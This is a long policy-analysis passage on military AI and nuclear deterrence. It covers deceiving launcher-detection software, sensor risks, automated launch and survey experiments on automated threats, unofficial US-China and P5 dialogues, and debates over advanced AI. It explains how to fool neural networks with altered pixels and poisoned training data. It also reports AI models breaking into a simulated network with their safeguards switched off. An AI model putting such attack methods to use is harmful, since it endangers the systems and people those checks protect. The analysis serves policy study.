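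Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest using generative adversarial networks, the competing programs that make realistic pictures of imaginary people, to make decoys that better imitate the signals military equipment gives off. They also suggest making real equipment seem fake. Software that detects fakes has to know what genuine signals look like, so a defender could add artificial flaws to its own radio traffic, and an attacker might then dismiss a real launcher as a decoy.

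A defender can also fool a neural network by altering the image, because the network adds up small pieces of evidence from many pixels. If the defender changes 10,000 pixels and each change lowers the network's score for "launcher" by 0.001, the score falls by 10, even though nobody looking at the picture would notice. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warn that a network fooled in this way can be wrong with high confidence. Training the network on altered images only partly protects it. The effect is harder for the defender to produce on a real truck than in a digital picture.

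A defender can mislead an attacker's detection software through its training data, before the search begins. The attacker has to train the software on launchers seen in peacetime, and the defender decides what the attacker sees. If every launcher on exercise travels with a fuel tanker, the software may learn to look for the two together. It will then do well on test pictures that also show both, but miss launchers that travel without a tanker in a war.

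A defender can also try to confuse an adversary instead of planting a particular false belief. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture, widely shared in 2019, that looks like a room until the viewer tries to name anything in it. They wonder whether armed forces could create the same effect with decoys, fake signals and carefully placed real equipment, so that neither software nor human analysts could make sense of the data.

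Geist and Blumenthal call a program that plans such deceptions a "fog of war machine". In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review for the journal Insight Turkey, Karadeniz (2025) writes that the book's version of these machines combines AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. The idea is plausible because each part already exists in some form. But Geist and Blumenthal do not report a test of the combination against a military's sensors.

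### Why an attacker cannot know its error rate

Rafael Loss argued in 2019 that software for recognizing missile launchers can be fully tested only in real use. Deception makes this problem worse, because a sensible defender saves its best tricks for wartime.

Suppose the software finds 98 of 100 launchers in peacetime, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has held back a disguise that would cut the number found to 50. On average, about seven launchers would survive an attack, five of them because of the possible disguise. Further peacetime tests would make the attacker surer of the figure of 98, but would not show whether the defender has the disguise.

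The attacker also learns little from the launchers its software overlooks. An analyst can look at the picture and correct the software when it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but an overlooked launcher raises no alarm to check, so the mistake goes unrecorded unless a spy or another sensor reveals it. An error rate based on the alarms alone would therefore make the software look better than it is.

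The defender can test more than the attacker can. Lin notes that a state knows its own launchers and submarines better than an attacker does, and can try out countermeasures against a simulated attack. However, the simulation may not resemble the attacker's secret software. Both sides would be guessing, but the attacker could lose its cities if it guessed wrong.

### How far a defender can rely on deception

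Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies don't rely more on deception, despite its usefulness, because commanders have usually improvised it and have been reluctant to spend resources on it. Even the British planners who convinced Germany that the Allies would invade France at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy worked informally. Geist and Blumenthal concede that a deception the enemy sees through is "worse than useless." For example, an obvious decoy may reveal that a real launcher is nearby.

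A disguise with a 1% chance of failing in any given week has a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in ten years. Critics can also object that the defender has to succeed every time, but a failure matters only if the attacker notices it, wants a war at that moment and can use it to find nearly every weapon. Finding nearly every weapon is easiest when a small force relies on one kind of cover.

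Using several kinds of sensor is a better answer to deception, because it forces the defender to build more convincing decoys. Lin accepts that extra sensors can rule out many false pictures because those pictures no longer fit all the data. But to weigh the sensors against each other, the software needs data on how often the defender can fool each one, which peacetime tests cannot provide.

Past competition between hiding and finding gives Geist's view some support. When ballistic missile defences appeared, states put several warheads on each missile and added devices to help them get through. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, dropped strips of reflective material and flew low. But countermeasures take time. The Soviet Union needed more than a decade to protect its submarines after learning that the US Navy was following them, and a crisis before a countermeasure is ready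 could be very dangerous.

RAND has since recommended that American forces use AI for deception, among other things, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). RAND lists the report among Edward Geist's publications, so it is not an independent second opinion.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes that the deception Geist describes could allow nuclear deterrence to hold, because an attacker could not trust what it saw. Geist and Blumenthal, however, expect a "more jittery world" in which governments cannot tell how strong their rivals are and even an honest attempt at openness might look like a trick. The Subversionists at RAND's workshops had warned that a state might use the same methods to blind an opponent's early-warning system before striking first.

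### When better information calms a crisis

In the Texas National Security Review (2026), Horowitz presents the cases for and against the idea that AI will help governments understand events well enough to avoid a mistaken war. If a missile takes 14 minutes to arrive and a warning centre needs six minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have eight minutes to decide. Software that could confirm the launch in two minutes would give them 12. They might use the extra time to discover that the alarm was false.

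In 2020 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the result of a two-year project with the University of California, Berkeley. It questions the long-standing assumption that crises become safer with better situational awareness, which here means the ability to understand what is happening, detect threats and tell a real attack from a false alarm.

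In *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues explain why the assumption made more sense in the Cold War. The sensors used to detect nuclear attack were mostly passive, stayed outside the opponent's territory and operated separately from those used in conventional war. Since about 2020, states have increasingly used the same networked sensors for both, so an attack meant to blind an army could also blind a nuclear warning system.

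The project lists six qualities that improve awareness, such as speed, precision and continuous coverage. It also lists eight features that can make a sensor dangerous in a crisis. For example, an intrusive sensor has to enter the opponent's territory or networks, and a pre-emptive one lets a state act before its opponent finishes what it is doing. The table gives the project's ratings for some of the technologies most relevant to hidden nuclear forces.

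| Technology | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic aperture radar | Precision | Pre-emptive; used for both nuclear and conventional missions |
| Groups of small satellites | Watch without gaps; hard to disable | Pre-emptive; used for both nuclear and conventional missions |
| Autonomous underwater vehicles | New viewpoints; watch without gaps | Intrusive; pre-emptive |
| Spying through computer networks | Hard to detect; watches without gaps | Intrusive; depends on secrecy |
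| AI analysis of sensor data | Speed; precision | Predictive; easy for an opponent to disrupt |

A sensor is most likely to calm a crisis if it operates from a distance and helps a government rule out an attack, and most likely to provoke one if it has to cross a border or can be used for targeting as well as warning. The same sensor can do both. For example, a satellite radar image that shows launchers still in their garrison may reassure a rival, but the same satellite could guide a strike on them an hour later. If a sensor is secret, a government also cannot easily use its findings to reassure an ally or an opponent without revealing the source.

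These ratings are expert judgements, and Hersman and colleagues do not calculate how much any feature raises the risk of war. The ratings are still useful for comparing sensors. For instance, they suggest that satellites are safer than underwater drones for watching a rival's forces, even if both produce equally good data.

AI analysis is rated "predictive" because it may let a government anticipate an opponent's actions instead of reacting to them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had a primitive version called VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, it was meant to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. The program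 contributed to the alarm in Moscow over a NATO exercise in 1983.

VRYAN failed because of its data, which supports Lonergan's view that better information will help deterrence only if the algorithms are reliable and the data is not badly biased. The way a system presents its data also matters. During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the warning system reported a missile launch to Stanislav Petrov, when its satellite had actually sensed a flash. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that reporting the flash itself would have made it easier to question the machine, although the officer on duty would then have needed longer to interpret it.

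### Why an insecure state might automate

A state that cannot hide its weapons well enough might try to make retaliation faster or more certain. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that a state is more likely to accept risky automation when it is less confident in its second strike. It might automate parts of its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or give machines a larger role in launch. A state that feels secure gains less from the extra speed and has more to lose from an accident.

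The same insecurity affects which mistakes a government tries hardest to avoid. American officials worry most about false alarms. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Chinese officials have been more afraid of missing a real attack, partly because they doubted their warning systems would detect a sudden strike. That gives China a reason to speed up warning with AI and to tolerate more false alarms.

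The Soviet Perimetr system shows that automation can be intended to make a hasty launch less likely. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to relieve their own leaders of the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if those leaders died. This may explain why Moscow kept it secret, since a system meant to frighten Washington would work only if Washington knew about it. But the officers' accounts differ on how automatic Perimetr was and whether it ever entered service.

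In 2026 Horowitz still found too little evidence to test the argument properly. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. Russia fits the argument less well, because it has one of the two largest arsenals but has still developed the Poseidon nuclear drone. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces. He may be right, but a theory based on how insecure a government feels is hard to disprove if almost any risky project can count as a sign of insecurity.

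A competing explanation is the type of government. Dictators who distrust their officers may want to replace some of them with machines. North Korea has both a small arsenal and a dictator, so observers could not tell from its choices which cause mattered more.

Governments also have strong reasons to limit automation. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work, test them thoroughly and dislike giving up control. Leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis. These reasons apply most to automatic launch and less to automated warning, where a government can tell itself that a person still decides.

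### Experiments on automated threats

A leader might also automate launch to make a threat more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so the other side may assume it is a bluff, but a computer programmed to fire would fire anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

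In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

All participants read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the second, he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. He either kept control of the decision to launch or left it to an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one of these two threats, while the MPs read both in random order.

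In the first survey, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning. This rose to 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. An automated threat raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would fire by 12.3 percentage points compared with a threat that Putin controlled. The share strongly opposed to defying Russia was 20% with automation and 10.9% without it.

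The second survey used milder wording, omitting the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers were different again.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
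|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if defied | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation had no significant effect on whether MPs believed the threat. But MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated, a shift equal to roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

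Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, estimate the effect on the public's belief in the threat at more than 13 points and call the results "meaningful but modest." The clearest finding across all three surveys is that explicit threats work better than vague ones. Automation's extra effect is less consistent, particularly among the people closest to power.

The scenario also removed the hardest problem for a state making such a threat, which is convincing an enemy that the system is switched on. The researchers told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was. A real government would be very unlikely to show an enemy its launch software, and it could gain some of the system's benefit by bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat need not be certain to frighten people, but they did not test how far doubt would weaken it.

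The surveys show how people might react when an aggressor uses automation to protect a conquest. They did not cover a disarming strike, so they provide no direct evidence that a state with exposed missiles would be safer from attack if it automated their launch.

### The risk of error

Automatic launch removes the person who might catch a false alarm. Suppose a warning system makes a serious mistake once every ten years, and the officer on duty catches 95% of such mistakes. One mistake would get past the officer about every 200 years. Without the officer, one would get through every ten years.

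A government could switch the system on only in a crisis. If it were on for two weeks a year, a mistaken launch would happen about once every 260 years, assuming false alarms were no more common in a crisis than at other times. They probably would be more common, because more aircraft and missiles would be moving and an enemy might be jamming the sensors. Nobody can calculate the real risk, because there are no recordings of actual nuclear attacks to train or test the software on.

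Testing can also miss ordinary faults. In 2007 a software error cut off navigation and some communications on eight American F-22 fighters when they crossed the International Date Line, a foreseeable event on a flight across the Pacific. In the Estonian scenario, a hacker might also start a nuclear war by making Russia's sensors falsely detect a NATO missile.

Keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem by itself. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect information from their automated system, even though the crews made the final decision to fire. In flight-simulator experiments, people given a very good but imperfect automatic aid can miss problems they would otherwise have noticed, and they sometimes follow its advice even when it contradicts their training.

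The British public seems to understand some of this. In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points but made no significant difference to the MPs' estimate. A leader trying to frighten an opponent may see that fear as an advantage, but the leader's own country would share the danger.

SIPRI suggested in 2020 that states might agree to ban automated launch, and Schwartz and Horowitz want such a ban to be legally binding. Schwartz and Horowitz think the surest protection for nuclear-armed states is to strengthen their second-strike forces, which would also make them less tempted to automate launch for defensive reasons. Geist's work suggests that AI could help by designing better decoys and disguises. An error in that software might expose some launchers, but this would be less dangerous than an error in an automated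 launch system, which could start a nuclear war.

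## Round tables and unofficial dialogues between nuclear rivals

Nuclear rivals would have to agree on a ban on automated launch or any limit on the search for hidden missiles. Their governments have made little progress on either, so most of the discussion has been unofficial. Participants broadly agree that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several groups have also warned about software that could find those weapons, but none has agreed on a limit.

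### What unofficial talks can do

Unofficial talks are either track 2, among experts alone, or track 1.5, which officials join in a private capacity. The United States and China have held a track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), written for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reviews that dialogue.

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in a track-two dialogue with China, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every issue. In such talks, he said, outside experts do that work and pass on their ideas, which governments can adopt or walk away from with "total deniability".

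Participants can speak freely because they cannot commit their governments, but this also makes the published findings cautious. Organisers often publish a summary that does not say who held which view. Experts who know how well their country's sensors work cannot tell a rival, and the other experts have to guess.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua University talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a track-two dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, meeting in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, a former US under-secretary of defense, has led the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts.

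Participants in the dialogue described their methods at a 2025 Brookings public event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered the memos some of its most useful work. If each country believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush unsafe systems into service, each has a reason to rush too. The memos weakened that argument, at least among the people who read them.

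The teams also worked through imagined crises, some of which involved both AI and the use of nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which either country could have caused the accident, and in later games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. This approach works well for accidents, which neither side wants, but would work less well for a disarming strike, because one side wants to find the missiles that the other wants to hide.

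Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which appeared shortly before official talks in May 2024, lists what the teams had agreed: weapons that use AI should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The list does not mention the survivability of nuclear forces.

The teams did not agree on common definitions. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms of a joint glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems", by comparing the definitions their governments had already published. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they also wanted to find out why the two countries understood it differently.

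Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle of human control over nuclear use when they met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Kahl presented this as a success for the dialogue. The dialogue may well have helped, but the order of events doesn't prove it, because governments had also taken up these issues before the Lima meeting. The United States, Britain and France set out principles for responsible nuclear states in 2022, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI directly in Geneva in May 2024.

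Ryan Hass of Brookings later called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks. In September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that more than two years had passed since the last official talks.

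Writing under their own names, some Chinese researchers have been more open about hidden nuclear forces. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays published by Tsinghua's project team, Qi Haotian writes that AI could help the stronger country find and strike the weaker one's nuclear forces, which would make removing the weaker country's second strike "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker country might feel it had to use its missiles or lose them.

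Qi recommends promises not to use nuclear weapons first. But an attacker could keep such a promise and still destroy launchers with conventional weapons.

Sun Chenghao, in the same collection, thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness in the near term. Sun would build on the Lima principle by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then extending it to other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

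### Experts from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The US State Department funded a study by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, of how these states view AI in nuclear command systems. Saltini (2023) reported the results in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*.

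The project held two workshops. At the first, specialists presented surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on the subject. Experts from five countries attended the second, which included two tabletop exercises about an adversary that appeared to be using AI. Many players chose traditional systems over AI. Players also seemed more willing to trust AI advice that matched what they already believed.

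Saltini found that all five states reject fully automated nuclear decisions but differ over what keeping a human "in the loop" requires. American, British and French statements were fairly clear. China had not said officially how the principle applied to nuclear weapons, and Russia's position was even harder to establish. The Lima statement clarified China's position a year later, at least on the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

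The workshop report discusses survivability only briefly. Saltini warns that AI could improve conventional weapons enough to threaten nuclear forces, which might push weaker states to launch on warning. The survey of national positions helps explain why a limit would be hard to negotiate. All five states consider AI especially valuable for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The United States is interested in using it to identify and track targets for counterforce attacks, while China says nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's nuclear forces.

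Saltini does not try to resolve this conflict in the recommendations. The main recommendation is a moratorium on high-risk AI models in nuclear command systems, with a scoring system to decide which models count as high-risk. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, the network's later project with two American partners, also concerns AI in nuclear operations.

Non-government experts from the same five countries met online on 24 June 2024. *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the summary by the organisers at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives several reasons why the five governments are wary of discussing AI in nuclear systems. They want to protect secrets, they are competing with each other, and some think the technology is immature or deny that it poses any risk. The five had not even issued a joint declaration that humans would remain responsible for nuclear decisions, but the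 experts thought one was achievable if governments kept it separate from their other disputes.

This group did discuss hidden forces. If a government believed that AI had enabled an adversary to find all its nuclear weapons, that belief would undermine its deterrent and could lead it to use the weapons earlier in a crisis. The Alarmists at RAND's workshops had made much the same argument. This time Russian and Chinese experts took part, although the summary doesn't record who raised the point. The experts suggested that the five governments tell each other which uses of AI they fear, but did not propose specific limits on surveillance.

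### The Pugwash meetings

Pugwash, an international organisation that has brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957, co-organised a meeting in Shanghai on 4 and 5 December 2019. Five American and 20 Chinese scholars and former officials attended. According to Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019), they mainly discussed arms control and regional proliferation.

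Pugwash held a workshop on AI in Rome on 13 July 2026, with 20 specialists in computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* discusses the search for weapons more directly than the accounts of the other dialogues do. It warns that AI can give a state detailed knowledge of a rival's forces without the rival's consent. Treaty inspectors, by contrast, collect only the information that the two sides have agreed to share. Uninvited surveillance may threaten the survivability of forces, encourage deception and pressure leaders to decide quickly.

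The workshop report lists AI that could "enable counterforce strategies" among the uses that future rules should cover. But most of its suggested measures address other dangers. These measures include better authentication of orders, restrictions on silent software updates and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. Pugwash says the report presents a range of views, not a consensus.

From 14 to 16 July, Pugwash helped run a larger assembly of Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI industry representatives at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. The assembly launched a declaration with six principles on AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that speakers repeatedly discussed what human control means when AI affects the information leaders receive. It does not mention the search for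 hidden forces.

### Sethi's four routes to instability

India and Pakistan are not among the five recognised states, so talks among those five leave them out, although SIPRI's regional workshops included experts from South Asia. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, gives an Indian specialist's assessment for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group that works on security in the region. The brief describes four ways in which military AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence:

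- Better intelligence and targeting could threaten second-strike forces.
- AI could break the encryption that protects nuclear command systems, or fabricate a nuclear threat.
- Faster operations could leave leaders less time to de-escalate.
- An exaggerated belief in the advantage that AI provides could lead a state to adopt riskier plans for escalation, for fear that an opponent would neutralise its forces.

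These dangers could reinforce each other. If Pakistan believed, rightly or wrongly, that India could find most of Pakistan's launchers, it might plan to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. India would then have less time to work out whether Pakistan was moving launchers defensively or to start an attack.

Sethi's brief recommends that every nuclear-armed state commit to human responsibility for nuclear decisions. It also recommends keeping early-warning networks physically separate from launch commands, using AI only to support decisions, and banning autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery. It calls on states to agree not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or crisis communications. These measures could reduce the risk of a false alarm or a hasty launch, but they would not make launchers harder to find.

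### Two American studies, 2025 and 2026

Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The paper identifies three risks: new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new ways for a conflict to become nuclear, and easier proliferation and nuclear terrorism. It also identifies three opportunities: more reliable warning of attack, more resilient deterrence and better tools for arms control.

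When Shaw and colleagues discuss vulnerability, they focus mostly on people. They call the data left by phones, apps and online purchases "digital exhaust". AI could search it for patterns that reveal who works with nuclear weapons and what they are doing. An adversary could then deceive, harass or blackmail those people. Shaw and colleagues conclude that secrecy can no longer protect nuclear forces as well as it once did.

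They give the example of a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 Russian soldiers in the occupied Donetsk region on New Year's Day 2023. The Russian government said the soldiers' phones had revealed their location. This explanation is plausible, but it also shifted blame away from the commanders who had put so many soldiers in one place.

A missile submarine deep at sea gives off no phone signals, but its crew's phones might show when it was about to leave port. As Bracken argued in 2016, mobile launchers are more exposed because technicians and guards travel with them.

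Several interviewees also worried about attacks on the information a president receives. An adversary could use fake recordings or corrupted data to hide a real attack or create a false alarm. Even without an adversary, a polished briefing written by AI might make the president think staff had carefully checked it.

Shaw and colleagues recommend that Congress create a national commission on innovation in nuclear security and find new ways to involve technology companies. The study reports a range of responses rather than a consensus, so it is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how likely those dangers are.

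The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group that atomic scientists founded in 1945, held a round table in Washington on 10 February 2026 with the Future of Life Institute. More than 60 people attended from government, industry, research and philanthropy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports three main findings:

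- Nuclear history offers useful lessons for AI but is an incomplete guide, partly because private companies lead AI development.
- The risk varies widely with how a state uses AI in its nuclear forces.
- Testing and norms lag behind new uses, and policymakers and AI developers do not understand each other's fields well enough.

FAS also offers five policy options, which participants did not necessarily endorse. The United States could set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, build a specialised testing system and try lower-risk uses first. It could also create regular channels between government, industry and outside experts, including track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues, and develop international norms gradually.

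The findings include only a brief warning about second-strike forces, which is that a state might use its weapons early if it feared an attacker's AI would find them. Yet participants thought there were practical ways to reduce the risks of AI in ISR without losing its benefits. FAS's list of lower-risk uses includes "imagery triage", in which software selects the images analysts should examine first, although someone hunting for mobile launchers needs the same software.

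FAS chose these uses partly because their failures are easier to manage. If the software overlooks a truck, an analyst may still find it later. But if the software does find the truck, that is a danger to the country hiding a missile on it.

### Why human control is easier to agree on

Most governments give up very little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because their leaders already want to decide themselves whether to use them. A government that secretly broke the promise would also expose its own country to the risk of an accidental nuclear war, so it has good reason to keep its word even if its rival cheats.

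Limiting the search for weapons is harder because one side may have much more to lose. Suppose one country can locate 60 of its rival's 100 launchers, while the rival cannot find any of the first country's submarines. A mutual ban would protect the 60 launchers but do nothing for the submarines, which were already safe. The first country might still accept the ban to make its rival less likely to fire early. But the rival would want inspections, because the first country could keep searching in secret and retain its advantage while the rival relaxed its guard.

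In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl explains why inspections would be difficult. AI software with military uses is likely to exist in both civilian and military networks. Even when a drone or satellite is clearly military, an observer cannot easily tell whether it uses AI. Kahl calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". Inspections could also expose the systems' weaknesses to a rival.

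Kahl suggests eight steps that the two countries could explore anyway, including a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. They could also share how they test AI used in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, but none of the eight steps would restrict the search for nuclear forces.

Sun, replying to the same paper, wants humans to keep control of nuclear command but thinks some intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems could eventually operate without constant human control, because they do not directly kill anyone. Under this approach, software could track a rival's launchers day and night without violating the Lima principle.

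Governments also need the same sensors to warn of attacks, watch conventional forces and check that others are obeying treaties, for example by counting launchers when a treaty limits their number. Rules about where forces can operate, such as the basing limits that Geist and Lohn proposed, may be more practical because a rival can check at least some of them without inspecting software.

Beijing and Washington may not agree on what the problem is. In APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) writes that Beijing blames worsening security threats on the unilateral actions of certain countries, not on the technologies themselves. A technical limit on AI would not address that complaint unless it also changed how the United States behaved. Jiang first recommends that the two countries' leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear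 weapons, and also wants their governments to explore further commitments to restraint.

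## The dispute over much more advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

Most assessments since 2016 are about what better software could do with sensors that militaries already have or are developing. In 2025 the debate widened to include AI that could do most of the work of scientists and engineers, and might therefore invent new sensors or make weapons much cheaper. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear deterrence would probably survive such AI. Govind Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead could build the means to defeat its rivals' deterrents before they could respond.

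### What depends on the answer

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the first country to build AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, because its rivals could still destroy it. If AGI breaks deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger no matter who builds it first, because threatened countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

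Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, were responding partly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI and had claimed that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure about this, and point out that nuclear weapons are fairly simple and not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, though hackers might reach the systems that carry launch orders. But this point applies only to hacking, since a drone can wreck a weapon that contains no computer.

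Nuclear deterrence also protects only what a country would risk its own destruction to defend. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with AGI might therefore win conventional wars around the world even if all its rivals' nuclear arsenals survived.

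### Finding the weapons

In the Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) examine the three ways to defeat retaliation: destroying the weapons, disabling command networks and intercepting missiles. They expanded on the argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

They largely agree with Stefanick's work on finding submarines and MacDonald's on finding mobile launchers. They accept that AI might greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search, but expect countermeasures such as decoys, jamming and nets over roads to keep some weapons hidden.

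Many of these countermeasures are cheap and old, so even a country that has fallen far behind in software can still use them, for example by hanging nets over roads to hide its launchers. Nets would help less if much more advanced AI found a way to detect the launchers under them, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani say they cannot rule out inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

### Disabling command networks

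Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that give warning of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American version has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and communications links.

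An attacker could already destroy some of these, such as fixed radars and transmitters. AI might help track mobile command posts. It would do little against command bunkers at least 700 metres underground, which are hard to destroy even when an attacker knows where they are.

The attacker also has to block every route a launch order could take. If a country has five independent routes and an attacker has an 80% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is 33%. With a 95% chance for each, it rises to 77%. A flaw shared by several routes would make the attacker's task much easier, so countries try to use different software and radio frequencies for each.

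Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine captains carry a letter from the prime minister, to be opened if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. Russia's Perimetr system has a similar purpose.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest to assess. The risk may grow as countries replace old analogue equipment with digital systems. He suggests that a cyberattack might delay retaliation without preventing it, which would help an attacker only if it was ready to find and destroy the defender's weapons during the delay.

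By December 2026, AI could break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in a separate test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category.

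The AISI result provides little direct evidence about NC3. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. Military operators would be watching for intruders, and their systems are more varied and more isolated. The models could also try repeatedly, whereas a failed attempt on a nuclear network might reveal the attack or look like the start of a war. Still, the test shows how quickly attackers' tools are improving. That strengthens the case for governments to search their own nuclear systems for weaknesses, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend.

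### Intercepting what survives

A missile defence has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit the real warheads, all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help predict the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But the software would have to learn from data about a rival's decoys, and the rival can hide that data or stage misleading missile tests.

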